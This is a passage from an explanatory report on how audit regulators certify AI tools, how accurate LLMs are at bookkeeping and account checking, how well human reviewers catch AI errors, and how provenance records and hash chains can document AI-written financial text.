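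The hypothetical firm considered building a more complex system that might have let auditors skip the minutes. It doubted that current models could be consistently good enough, and decided that having a person read the minutes was a more efficient way to get the confidence it needed. The FRC published this example in March 2026 and models have improved since, so a firm that ran the tests today might decide differently. If so, it would need a lower tolerance for faults, because nobody would be reading the minutes to catch them. In the FRC's contract-review example, people already don't check each of the tool's classifications.

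### What the FRC found at the six largest UK firms

Real firms had less thorough procedures when the FRC last examined them in detail. The FRC's *Thematic Review*, published on 24 June 2025, covers certification at BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. The FRC requested information in April 2024 and met the firms that summer, so the findings describe practice more than two years ago. The review covers all automated tools that help auditors assess risk or gather evidence, most of which did ordinary data analysis. At the time, the firms used generative AI only for things like chatbots that assist staff. The FRC relied mainly on documents and the firms' own answers, and looked at only a small sample of tools.

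All six firms had a certification process that included testing, though some had no formal written policy for it. None formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. Firms that monitored their tools mostly counted how many teams used the popular ones, typically to manage software licences.

Measuring the effect is hard because nobody has a list of the errors that auditors missed. But a firm could keep doing the traditional procedure alongside the tool on a small random sample of audits and count the errors each found that the other missed.

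Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in the templates they used to approve it. The others said they told staff about limitations in training and guidance. The audit team may get the same information either way, but if the template omits the limitations, the people who sign it may not have considered them. Less widely used tools typically came without formal training, although they might have written guidance.

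The FRC found other ways for a tool to escape scrutiny:

- Some firms exempted tools that only a few teams used from central certification, and left those teams to assess them.
- Some older tools had never been through the formal process.
- Some British firms did no testing of their own on tools that their global network had certified.
- Firms generally relied on each tool's owner to notice when it needed recertifying. Two asked owners for a yearly confirmation, and one recertified every tool at least once every three years.
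- Firms generally didn't monitor whether teams used only approved tools. They relied on measures such as blocking unauthorised downloads, which won't stop someone from opening a chatbot in a web browser unless the firm blocks the site too.

The firms acknowledged that their processes might not cover the extra risks of AI and were planning changes, which the FRC urged them to make as soon as possible. The examples in the FRC's 2026 guidance describe a hypothetical firm, so the guidance isn't evidence that the firms made these changes.

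*Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (IAASB, 2026) reports that firms are adopting tiered certification, which generally means stricter approval for riskier tools, along with continuing monitoring and procedures for reporting tools that behave strangely. In 2024, by contrast, most of the six UK firms put every centrally certified tool through the same process, whatever its risk. Adoption of the new practices varies significantly between firms, and the evidence comes from what participants said at the IAASB's international roundtables in late 2025 rather than from inspections.

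### The quality-management rules

Certification gets its legal force from general rules on how audit firms manage quality. The IAASB's standard, ISQM 1, has applied since December 2022, and the FRC has adopted a UK version. The standard requires each firm to set objectives for the quality of its work, identify what could prevent it from meeting them, design responses, and evaluate the whole system at least once a year. Under paragraph 32(f), one objective must be that the firm obtains or develops, implements, maintains and uses appropriate technology.

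ISQM 1 does not mention certification, so a firm could comply in another way if it worked as well. The standard's objective also covers technology from outside suppliers. A firm remains responsible for its own quality management system when it uses a tool from its global network, so a British firm can't defend a bad tool by saying its American affiliate tested it. A separate standard, ISA 220, makes the partner who leads each audit responsible for how the team uses the tool.

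In the United States, the PCAOB's new quality control standard, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026. It replaces standards that the PCAOB adopted from the accounting profession in 2003. Like ISQM 1, it requires firms to identify and respond to risks to audit quality, which can include faulty or misused tools, and it has no separate approval procedure for AI.

The PCAOB adopted QC 1000, its new quality control standard, in May 2024. In August 2025 it postponed the standard's effective date by a year (Bramwell, 2025, *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year*). It loosened the standard on 9 September 2026 (PCAOB, 2026), and the SEC approved the changes on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The effective date stayed the same (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before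 new accounting quality regulation*).

The most important change for AI tools is probably the loss of the "External QC Function", which would have required the largest firms to have an outsider review how they had judged their own quality systems. The reviewer might have asked why the firm considered its certification process effective, but would not have tested a tool such as a lease finder. Soyoung Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that the board voted unanimously for the changes in response to concerns about costs and how workable some provisions were.

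Under another amendment, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit now has to consider whether other audits have a similar one only if the deficiency led or could lead to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. This is reasonable for one auditor's mistake but riskier for a fault in a shared tool, because a missed lease that is trivial in one company's accounts could be material in another's. The words "could lead" may well cover that case, but a firm that wanted to avoid the work could read them narrowly.

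The PCAOB also cut how long firms must keep quality-control records from seven years to five, while American auditors must keep the audit file for seven. If a firm holds its certification records only as part of its quality system, it could discard the evidence that a tool worked after five years, even though it must wait two more years to discard an audit that relied on the tool.

### Which texts bind, and what other regulators do

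In December 2025, the IAASB decided to issue guidance on how ISQM 1 applies to AI that adds no requirements. *International News*, published by Singapore's accountancy body, ISCA, lists the first of four planned guides under 11 November 2026.

IFIAR, the forum of audit regulators from 56 jurisdictions, can't bind firms either. It has published two reports on audit technology, *Use of technology in the audit* in March 2025 and a second in April 2026. According to Accounting Academy's *IFIAR 2026 report on the use of technology in audits*, the second report encourages firms to set up a defined governance system, keep improving it, and make sure the whole firm follows its policies. This is close to what ISQM 1 already requires for quality in general.

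| Text | Status | What it asks of firms that use AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| ISQM 1 | Binding where a country has adopted it, as the UK has | Appropriate technology, as part of a wider system for managing quality |
| QC 1000 | Binding from 15 December 2026 for audits under PCAOB standards | Identify and respond to risks to quality, including those from tools |
| EU Audit Directive, Article 24a | Binding through national law | Internal quality control and effective safeguards for information systems |
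| FRC guidance, March 2026 | Advice | Consider three risks and four kinds of safeguard |
| IAASB guides, from November 2026 | Advice | Apply ISQM 1 to AI tools |
| IFIAR reports, 2025 and 2026 | Observations and advice | Govern tools formally across the firm |

A firm that departs from the FRC's guidance does not in itself break any rule. But if its tool then fails, an inspector can ask about the precautions listed in the guidance, and the firm will have to explain why its own approach met ISQM 1. The guidance can therefore influence firms more than its legal status suggests, provided that inspectors look at certification.

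The Canadian Public Accountability Board (CPAB) states in *Technology in the Audit* that its inspections cover how firms develop, certify, deploy and maintain automated tools, both centrally and on individual audits. Checking both matters because a team that hasn't read the instructions can misuse even a well-tested tool. In *The use of artificial intelligence in the audit* (2024), CPAB reported that it had seen only limited use of AI in the audits it inspected. By March 2026, CPAB (2026) reported increased use and said that firms would need to address the additional risks.

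France relies on auditors' existing duties. Hong Tran explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Statutory Audit* that auditors there may use AI but remain subject to strict professional, ethical and legal standards. The main French text the paper cites is a December 2024 report by the auditors' professional body, not by a regulator.

Japan's audit oversight board is moving from inspecting the four largest firms every two years to monitoring them year-round, with dedicated inspectors for each firm, according to Starling Insights' *Japan Intensifies Scrutiny of Big Four Auditors* (2026). The board gave the advance of AI in auditing as one reason, alongside accounting fraud and the growing role of smaller firms. More frequent contact suits AI tools because a supplier could update a model several times in the two years between inspections.

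## How well people check AI output

Most rules on AI in financial reporting depend on a person catching a tool's errors before anyone relies on its output. How well this works depends on how often the tool is wrong and what share of its errors the reviewer notices. Researchers know a fair amount about how often models are wrong but much less about what reviewers catch. There seems to be no good estimate of the share of an LLM's errors that auditors catch on real audits.

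### How accurate models are at bookkeeping

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most detailed public tests of AI bookkeeping. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, built the test with Ramp, a finance software company. Accounting experts wrote 160 month-end tasks for ten invented companies, such as reconciling two sets of records or calculating unpaid expenses. On average, a model has to find and read 7.5 files for each task, and another model grades its answer against about 14 criteria.

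In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. By late November the highest score was 71.5%, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%, scores too close to rank. Mercor has since cut the test to 100 tasks, which may explain part of the improvement.

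Models get few tasks completely right. In July, each model tried every task eight times. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts, or more than 21.5% completely right at least once. Mercor reports that the newer models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try. An answer that meets 13 of 14 criteria may be good work, but the reviewer doesn't know which criterion it failed.

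These scores probably understate how well models do ordinary bookkeeping, because the designers chose tasks on which three leading models had scored badly. The designers also left out tax, audit and external reporting. A company can't use 71.5% as an estimate of its own tool's accuracy.

The kinds of mistakes a model makes matter more to a reviewer than its score. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models in July, and found that 59% to 79% of each model's failures were reasoning errors. The models usually found the right documents and then misapplied them. For example, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted funds. A reviewer who checked only that the report existed and the amount was right would have approved the entry.

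Bookkeeping over several months is harder still, because an error in January's closing balance carries into February's opening balance. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes a 2025 test, AccountingBench, in which models did poorly at closing a real company's books using a year of its data. Developers have since replaced those models with much better ones.

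The best model scored 57.86% with partial credit on questions about published company filings in June 2026, and no model answered more than 46% perfectly, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026). The top score rose to 60.60% by the end of August, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026). The best models scored above 70% on comparing results with forecasts, but no model scored above 23% on building a financial model. A firm that reviews all AI output equally closely is therefore probably spending too long on simple lookups.

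### How accurate models are at checking accounts

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a company's accounts were consistent. It used the accounts of 43 large American companies, with one number changed in some copies so that, for instance, the cash flow statement no longer agreed with the balance sheet. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model flagged 95% to 100% of the unaltered accounts as inconsistent, so a flag was little evidence of an error.

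One model caught every altered number and raised no false alarms, though the test included only 43 unaltered sets. When Panda rounded the figures, as companies do in published accounts, the model caught only 79% of the altered numbers.

American companies attach a machine-readable tag to each figure in their filings, and choosing the wrong tag is a common error. *FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on real tagging errors. Given two items and asked which of three errors linked them, GPT-4o was right 92% of the time. When it had to find the wrong tags itself, it found any in only 9% of cases, and the best model did so in 12%. *FinTagging* (2025) found a similar gap, with models extracting numbers well but struggling to match them to the full American list of more than 17,000 tags. Both studies used models that are now old, and current ones would surely do better.

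Auditors have long used software with fixed rules to flag unusual bookkeeping entries, such as ones posted at midnight. These rules produce so many false alarms that a model doesn't have to be very accurate to beat them. In *AuditCopilot*, LLMs consistently did better than the rules on both artificial and real ledgers.

### When people accept wrong output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. The experiment closest to reviewing a financial report is *Bias in the Loop*, in which 2,784 people checked AI-extracted values against tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and either accepted each value or flagged it as wrong. Participants who had to correct each value they flagged accepted more wrong values than those who did not.

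The researchers assigned this requirement at random, so it probably caused the difference. Audit software that requires a written explanation for every rejected output, but not for accepted ones, could have the same effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI also caught errors more reliably, but this is weaker evidence that scepticism helps, because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random and sceptical people may be more careful for other reasons.

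In another study, people followed an AI's wrong suggestions 79.8% of the time, according to gentic.news' *Wharton Study*. The participants were answering short reasoning puzzles and had little to lose. Auditors have more training and can lose their licences, so they probably do better, but they may still miss more than a few errors.

### When auditors discount sound output

Auditors can also trust a machine too little. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, tested this in an experiment on a bank's estimate of its loan losses. An earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, reports the details. The 170 participants were audit seniors, who typically have a few years' experience. All received the same evidence from their own firm that the bank had set aside too little money. Half were told the evidence came from the firm's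 human specialists, and half were told it came from the firm's AI system.

When the bank had used a structured method based on market data, auditors who thought the evidence came from AI proposed an average adjustment of 11.20, which is 43% less than the 19.81 proposed by those who thought it came from people. When the bank had relied on its loan officers' judgment, the averages were 19.94 for AI and 22.13 for people, a difference that could easily have been chance.

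The researchers assigned the source at random and kept the evidence the same, so the experiment can show that the AI label caused the smaller adjustments. The evidence on the role of the bank's method is weaker, because the interaction between source and method was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included 29 people who had been excluded for misremembering details of the case. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and the auditors were judging a made-up bank using a system they had never seen.

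Later work suggests that the discount depends on circumstances. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, argue that auditors rely more on the human or AI label when they aren't thinking hard about the evidence. Gies College of Business (2025) describes research in which an audit firm's explanation of how its system adapts affected how much people relied on the system. Goizueta Business School's *The Use of AI in Financial Reporting* reports that financial managers' willingness to accept an adjustment based on an auditor's AI depended on whether their own company used AI. Moone (2026), in *Study*, writes that experienced auditors who don't know AI well may be the most reluctant, and reports on self-affirmation as a remedy.

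People may accept wrong output in one setting and reject sound output in another because each is the easier choice. In the greenhouse gas experiment, participants who accepted the AI's value could move on to the next table. In the loan experiment, accepting the AI's evidence would have meant asking the client for a larger correction. If this is the explanation, auditors would believe a tool that reports no problem, even when it is wrong, and doubt one that reports a large misstatement, even when it is right.

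Researchers could test directly whether auditors are less likely to correct an AI's errors when those errors favour the client. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which education experts all marked the same student work alongside a score that was deliberately wrong. The researchers randomly labelled the score as human or AI, and made it too harsh or too lenient. An audit version could randomly make an AI's estimate too high or too low, and compare how often auditors corrected each kind of error.

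### What happens in real firms

*Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) combined a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI-based accounting software. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week, and the firms closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner. But 62% of the accountants worried about errors, according to CFO Dive.

According to Stanford GSB, the records also show that senior accountants tended to step in when the software reported low confidence, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even then. The junior staff gained less from the software as a result. This is some of the best evidence that people in real firms let flagged errors through, although it doesn't include the share of errors that either group caught.

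It is difficult to tell how much of the productivity gain AI caused, because the firms chose to adopt it, and well-run firms may have adopted it sooner and closed their books faster anyway. According to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), nearly all the accountants surveyed worked for the partner company or used its software. People who had tried the software and given up were therefore probably missing. Choi and Xie recognised this self-selection problem and registered a plan for an experiment in which about 300 accountants would do the same tasks with or without AI.

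In *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) looked at audit quality instead. They used the résumés of more than 310,000 employees to estimate how much 36 large audit firms had invested in AI staff. A one-standard-deviation increase in this investment was associated with a 5% lower chance that a client later had to restate its accounts. This is a relative reduction, such as from 10% of clients to 9.5%.

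This study covers older kinds of AI, and firms that hired more AI staff may have improved their audits in other ways at the same time. Restatements also reflect only the errors that someone found. If an AI tool made auditors miss more errors and nobody else caught them, restatements could fall while the accounts got worse.

### From six missed errors to 186

This example uses invented numbers to show how review depends on time. If a company's AI tool produces 1,000 outputs a month, reviewers who spend five minutes on each need about 83 hours. If 2% of the outputs are wrong and the reviewers catch 70% of those 20 errors, they miss six.

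Suppose the tool produces 10,000 outputs a month, of which 200 are wrong, and the company still allows only 83 hours for review. The reviewers can spend 30 seconds on each output or review only some of them properly.

| How the company reviews 10,000 outputs | Hours | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes on each, catching 70% | 833 | 140 | 60 |
| 30 seconds on each, catching 20% | 83 | 40 | 160 |
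| Five minutes on a random 1,000 | 83 | 14 | 186 |
| Five minutes on the riskiest 1,000, which contain 60% of the errors | 83 | 84 | 116 |

Reviewing the riskiest outputs works best if the company can identify them, but it still misses 116 errors, about 19 times as many as before. Reviewing a random 1,000 outputs catches the fewest errors, but it lets the company estimate the total, as an auditor does with a random sample of contracts. A company could therefore reasonably do some of both.

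A more accurate model would help, but if reviewers spend 30 seconds on each output, the error rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.075% for them to miss only six errors again.

People also get worse at finding errors as errors get rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for objects in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An accountant who has approved 200 correct lease summaries in a row is also unlikely to read the next one as carefully as the first, although reading a lease is different from searching a picture. Suppose a better model cut the share of summaries with an error from 2% to 0.5%, and the catch rate fell from 70% to 40% as a result. Summaries with an uncaught error would fall from 6 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, compared with 1.5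 in 1,000 if the catch rate had stayed at 70%.

### Citations to sources

The FRC's example tools cite the passage behind each point. *Show Your Work* (2026) tests a stricter citation rule on questions about the filings of 45 large American companies. Every answer must include an exact quotation that software can check, and the software compares the answer with the company's own tagged figures. The model must give no answer when the pages provided don't contain one.

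Checking cited sources should catch most invented ones, but it doesn't help much with omissions. One APEX-Accounting task concerned a law firm that had wrongly recorded $23,500 of lawyers' fees as an expense. Muse Spark 1.1 found the relevant bills but never opened the addendum that determined how to treat them, and concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment. Its citations could all have been accurate, so a reviewer would have caught the error only by asking which documents the model hadn't read.

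### Forming a view first

A reviewer who estimates a growth rate before seeing the model's figure is less likely to accept a bad one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested similar designs on 199 people who used an AI to help choose healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that made people think for themselves, such as having them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants liked these designs least.

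Forming a view before seeing the AI's output uses up much of the time the tool saves, so it makes sense for the growth rate in a goodwill forecast but not for 10,000 invoice matches.

### Planted errors

A firm can also plant known errors in the AI output its staff review and count how many they catch. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The firm would have to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers missed before they reached the accounts.

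Planting known errors in AI output makes errors less rare, which may keep reviewers alert. More importantly, it lets firms measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, which they otherwise have to guess. The measurement is rough unless the firm plants many errors. If reviewers catch 35 out of 50, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 56% to 81%. The measured rate will also be too high if the planted errors are mostly wrong digits and the real ones are mostly errors of reasoning. Firms could fix this by planting real mistakes that their own tools made in testing.

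### A second model as checker

Suppose a second model catches 60% of the 20 errors in the original 1,000 outputs, and human reviewers catch 70% of the remaining eight. On average, 2.4 errors get through, compared with six without the second model. But this assumes that reviewers are no worse at catching the errors the second model missed, which are probably harder to catch.

The models in APEX-Accounting sometimes made the same mistakes. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both posted the same wrong cost difference because they took it from the same source. In another, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of a new lease as the company's total. But different models also have different weaknesses. Claude Fable 5 solved 16 tasks that Muse Spark 1.1 never solved, and the reverse was true of 18 others.

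A checker can also raise false alarms. If it flags 10% of the 980 correct outputs, reviewers get 98 false alarms along with 12 real errors, and they may well start dismissing the flags. *Priced, not passed* (2026) tries to weigh missed errors against false alarms by putting a price on each in Brazilian tax filings. A missed defect costs the fine multiplied by the chance of a tax audit, and a false alarm is priced by the hours someone spends investigating it. An AI agent found all 15 defects that involved an unfamiliar date format, while fixed rules found none. The agent found only 20 of the 45 defects in which the researchers had reworded the meaning, and without the date defects it was not clearly cheaper than the rules.

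Models check answers much more accurately when they have something reliable to check against. The model that grades APEX-Accounting answers matches human experts' grades 97% of the time, because experts have already written down what a correct answer must contain. *FinVerify* (2026) similarly checks an AI agent's answers to questions about American companies against figures the companies have already filed. This should work well for an analyst studying last year's accounts, but an auditor testing this year's revenue has no filed figure to compare it with and has to use contracts and bank statements instead.

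### Will juniors learn to review?

Junior accountants have traditionally learned the job by reconciling accounts and reading contracts, work that firms are now giving to AI. An accountant who has split the price of a dozen contracts between machines and maintenance will probably notice when a model does it wrong, but one who has only approved a model's answers may not. MIT Sloan reports that Choi and Xie raise as an open question how firms should prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI.

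The finding that seniors review AI output better than juniors is consistent with the worry that accountants will develop weaker judgment if AI does their routine work, but doesn't prove it. Seniors may be better because weaker accountants left the profession or because they have dealt with more clients. No study seems to have followed accountants over time to see whether using AI weakens their judgment.

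The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The clinics didn't assign patients at random, so other changes could explain part of the drop. These doctors were experienced, and juniors who never learn to find growths without AI could end up worse off.

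Much of the routine work that AI can take over teaches juniors little. An accountant learns something from the first 20 bank reconciliations but probably not much from the next 500. Spreadsheets replaced most adding by hand, but auditors can still tell when a total looks wrong. A firm could use some of the time AI saves to give juniors a wider range of difficult cases to solve unaided before they see the model's answer.

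A junior hired in 2026 may not lead an audit until the late 2030s, which is too long for firms to wait to find out whether juniors who train with AI learn to catch errors. Firms could find out sooner by randomly choosing some new recruits to work without AI for their first year, then testing how many planted errors they catch compared with recruits who used it. By the time these recruits are partners, models may be so accurate that this skill matters less, but a firm that relies on that and is wrong will have few people left who can check the work.

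## What provenance records and audit trails can prove

An inspector reviewing an audit two years later has to rely mostly on what the team wrote down to tell whether anyone checked an AI output. Auditing standards specify what the audit file must contain, but not which prompts, outputs and model versions to keep.

### What an outsider must be able to follow

ISA 230, the international documentation standard, requires that an experienced auditor with no link to the audit be able to follow the file. The UK version, the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025), requires the file to show what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what significant judgments it made. The file must also identify the items tested, who did and reviewed the work, and when. The American standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, applies nearly the same test.

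Neither standard accepts an auditor's spoken explanation as sufficient support. If a team asks an LLM to search 300 contracts for rejection clauses and saves neither the prompt nor the answer, the team cannot prove it did the work by recalling that the search found nothing.

American auditors must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing their report, down from 45 days. Bramwell points out in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the shorter limit leaves less time for improper alterations. The 14-day limit applied to the largest firms first and now covers all firms for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. British auditors have 60 days from the date of the report.

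American auditors keep the audit file for seven years. The UK standard sets a minimum of ordinarily five years, while *Reviewing audit file assembly procedures*, from ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, gives at least six. In both countries, auditors may add to a finished file if they record who made the addition, when and why, but they may not delete anything before the retention period ends.

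AS 1215's documentation rules are harder to apply when an LLM selects the items to test. An auditor who tests every payment over $10,000 can describe that criterion in the file instead of listing the payments, because anyone can apply it again and get the same list. If the auditor tests every contract that an LLM scored 5 or more, a second run might select different contracts, so the file should list the contracts and their scores.

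AS 1215 also requires the file to include copies or abstracts of significant contracts the auditor inspected. An AI summary might pass as an abstract, but if it left out the customer's right to reject the machine, a reader of the file could not discover the omission, so a copy of the contract is much safer.

### What the FRC expects firms to record

The FRC's *AI in audit* (June 2025) divides the documentation of AI tools between the firm's central records and each audit's file. The table lists the main items.

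| Subject | Central records | Audit file |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does and how it helps to assess risk or obtain evidence | A brief version of the same |
| Version | When the firm approved and retired each version | The versions of the tool and model the team used |
| Settings, prompts and data | How the firm developed the tool, and the data it used to train or test it | Any settings the team changed, and the prompts and data it entered |
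| Grounds for use | The conditions in which the tool is appropriate | How this audit met them, and how the team made sure the data were complete and accurate |
| Approval | The main steps in certification | Evidence that the firm approved the tool for this audit |
| Results | Guidance on interpreting the output | How the team used the output to reach its conclusion |

The more audits a tool serves, the more the FRC expects the firm to document centrally. An audit team may leave out the version number if the software blocks every version except the latest approved one, and the firm can record the approval centrally if the approval covers all audits. This avoids a lot of repetition, but an outsider then needs both the team's and the firm's records to follow the work.

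The guidance adds no new requirements, as the FRC (2025) said when announcing it. It is also meant to prevent excessive documentation, which takes time away from the audit. If an LLM researches a company's industry and the auditor checks every output against the source it cites, the FRC thinks the team may be able to record less about the tool. That is sensible for the facts in the output, because the source is now the evidence for them. But citations don't show what the LLM left out, so the team should still keep the prompt as a record of what they asked it to look for.

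The FRC is more lenient with tools that don't carry out audit procedures, such as software that drafts working papers and chatbots that answer questions about the firm's methods. The file may not need to mention these tools if an experienced auditor could understand the audit without knowing about them. This is reasonable for a tool that only improves the grammar. But a tool that drafts the auditor's conclusion on a goodwill forecast could influence the opinion as much as one that tests the forecast, and the file might contain no record of it.

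### Six refunds and 494 wrong descriptions

In the FRC's worked example, a hypothetical audit firm builds a tool to test journals, the individual entries in a company's books, for fraud. The tool combines fixed rules with a model that scores how unusual each journal is. The firm keeps the rules because the model may overlook a suspicious combination of accounts if staff use it every week. The tool also has to show which features made a journal unusual.

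In the audit of a listed retailer, the model flags some journal entries because their amounts are unusual for entries with that description posted at that time. The auditors find that the amounts are correct. They then check similar entries that the model didn't flag and find that those have the wrong description, although the transactions are genuine.

In a hypothetical example, 500 journals have the description "customer refund", 494 for about £20,000 and six for about £40. The model flags the six, which turn out to be ordinary refunds. The other 494 are mislabelled payments to suppliers. If the tool had given only a score, the auditors could have cleared the six refunds without checking the other 494 journals.

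The audit team records that the tool uses AI and that the data met the conditions for using it. The team also explains why it concluded that none of the journals was fraudulent and why it believes the wrong descriptions are confined to those journals. The file doesn't need to include the tool's version number, because the audit software allows only the latest approved version. An outsider can follow the reasoning without knowing the model's internal calculations, because the auditors based their conclusion on what they found when they investigated.

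### A complete record for one sentence

An LLM credited the manufacturer's 6% revenue growth to "strong demand", although the growth came from higher prices. If the accountant who asked for the sentence corrects it before it goes into the strategic report, the records in this table would together let an outsider reconstruct how the sentence came about. No single rule requires the company to keep all of them.

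| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Source cells | Results workbook, income statement sheet, cells C5 (this year, £400.0 million) and D5 (last year, £377.4 million) |
| Tagged data | Revenue; the manufacturer; year to 31 December; pounds; 400,000,000 |
| Model | Supplier, model name, exact version and settings |
| Prompt | "Write one sentence on this year's revenue, using the attached figures." |
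| Output | "Revenue rose 6% to £400.0 million on strong demand." |
| Edit | The accountant replaced "on strong demand" with "as higher prices outweighed a small fall in volumes" |
| Review | The financial controller compared the sentence with both cells and with the sales team's analysis of prices and volumes |
| Times | Output 10:02, edit 10:40, review 17:20, record locked 18:05 |

The tagged data are in XBRL, the format listed companies use to label the figures in their financial statements for computers to read. Each tag identifies the item, the company, the period and the currency. XBRL International's *Auditing with AI?* (2025) notes that such labels help AI tools interpret figures accurately. Software could use the tags to find this year's and last year's revenue and check the 6%.

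But an XBRL tag is only the last step in the audit trail. It doesn't show which contracts make up the £400 million or who calculated the total, and a company can attach a correct tag to a wrong number. Tagging rules for listed companies also mainly cover the financial statements, so the sentence in the commentary would usually have no tag of its own.

The record is most useful for showing what information the model lacked. The accountant gave the model two revenue figures and nothing on prices or volumes, so a reader can see that "strong demand" had no basis in the data. Keeping the original output beside the edited sentence also lets the company count how often its staff correct the model's explanations.

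### How a hash chain exposes a later edit

Whoever controls the record could change it afterwards. One defence is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string.

In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling AI agents that numbers its log entries and links them this way:

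fingerprint of entry n = SHA-256(fingerprint of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n)

In a toy version with small numbers, each entry's fingerprint is the remainder when 10 times the previous fingerprint, plus the entry's time written as a number, is divided by 97. The chain starts from 0, so the output at 10:02 gets the remainder of 1,002 ÷ 97, which is 32. The edit at 10:40 gets the remainder of (320 + 1,040) ÷ 97, which is 2.

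Suppose the board approved the annual report at 16:00, before the controller's review at 17:20. Someone later changes the recorded time of the review to 15:20 so that it appears to have come first.

| Entry | Time | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Output | 10:02 | 32 | 32 |
| 2. Edit | 10:40 | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Review | 17:20, changed to 15:20 | 91 | 85 |
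| 4. Record locked | 18:05 | 96 | 36 |

If the forger changes only the time, a checker who recalculates the chain gets 85 for entry 3, where the log still has 91. If the forger also replaces the 91 with 85, the mismatch moves to entry 4, where the log has 96 but the calculation now gives 36. A forger who can rewrite the whole log can put 36 there too, leaving no break in the chain.

Only a copy of the original 96, kept where the forger can't reach it, would expose this last change. The company could send the latest fingerprint to its auditor or an outside timestamping service every evening. Without an outside copy, someone could also delete the most recent entries, since the shortened chain would still pass the check. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out more generally that a log kept entirely inside an organisation doesn't remove the need to trust that organisation.

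Sending a fingerprint to an outsider doesn't reveal the document, which matters for unpublished results. In the aiAuthZ design, the operator can also erase old confidential text and still verify the chain, because the chain contains only fingerprints of the text. An inspector could then confirm that a decision was made and what the outcome was, but not read the erased text.

ISA 230 and AS 1215 don't require hash chains. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that it doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection. The logging requirement won't apply before December 2027, and the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include preparing or auditing accounts.

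### Four claims about the same sentence

The record of the revenue sentence supports four claims to very different degrees: that the sentence came from a particular model and set of figures, that nobody has altered the record, that a person checked the sentence, and that the sentence is correct.

A provenance record is good evidence of an analysis's origin if software writes each entry as the event happens. An accountant who fills in the model version from memory a week later could easily get it wrong. An automatic record shows which figures the model received, but not whether the model used them. A figure of 6% in the analysis, for example, could in principle have come from a press article in the model's training data.

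A hash chain, together with an outside copy of its latest hash, also makes the record strong evidence that the entries have not changed since the software wrote them. It does not show whether the entries were true.

The record is weak evidence that anyone checked the sentence. It shows only that someone used the controller's account to approve it at 17:20. The controller may have studied the sales analysis for ten minutes, or may have clicked "approve" without opening it. Software could log which documents the controller opened and for how long, but that wouldn't prove the controller read them.

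Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses an invented example to explain what such a claim would need. A firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. One email has a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, that email disproves the claim. For another email, the records from the agent, the permission server and the mail system match and show that a person gave permission before the agent sent it, but they can't show what the approver understood.

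The claim "our staff review all AI-written text" is too vague to check by Zhao's definition. The company would have to specify which text and period it means, what counts as a review, which records would prove or disprove the claim, and who writes those records. A checkable version might be "For every AI-written sentence in this year's strategic report, someone other than the author opened the source before the board met." A single exception would disprove this version, and the company would need a complete list of the AI-written sentences and a log entry for each to prove it.

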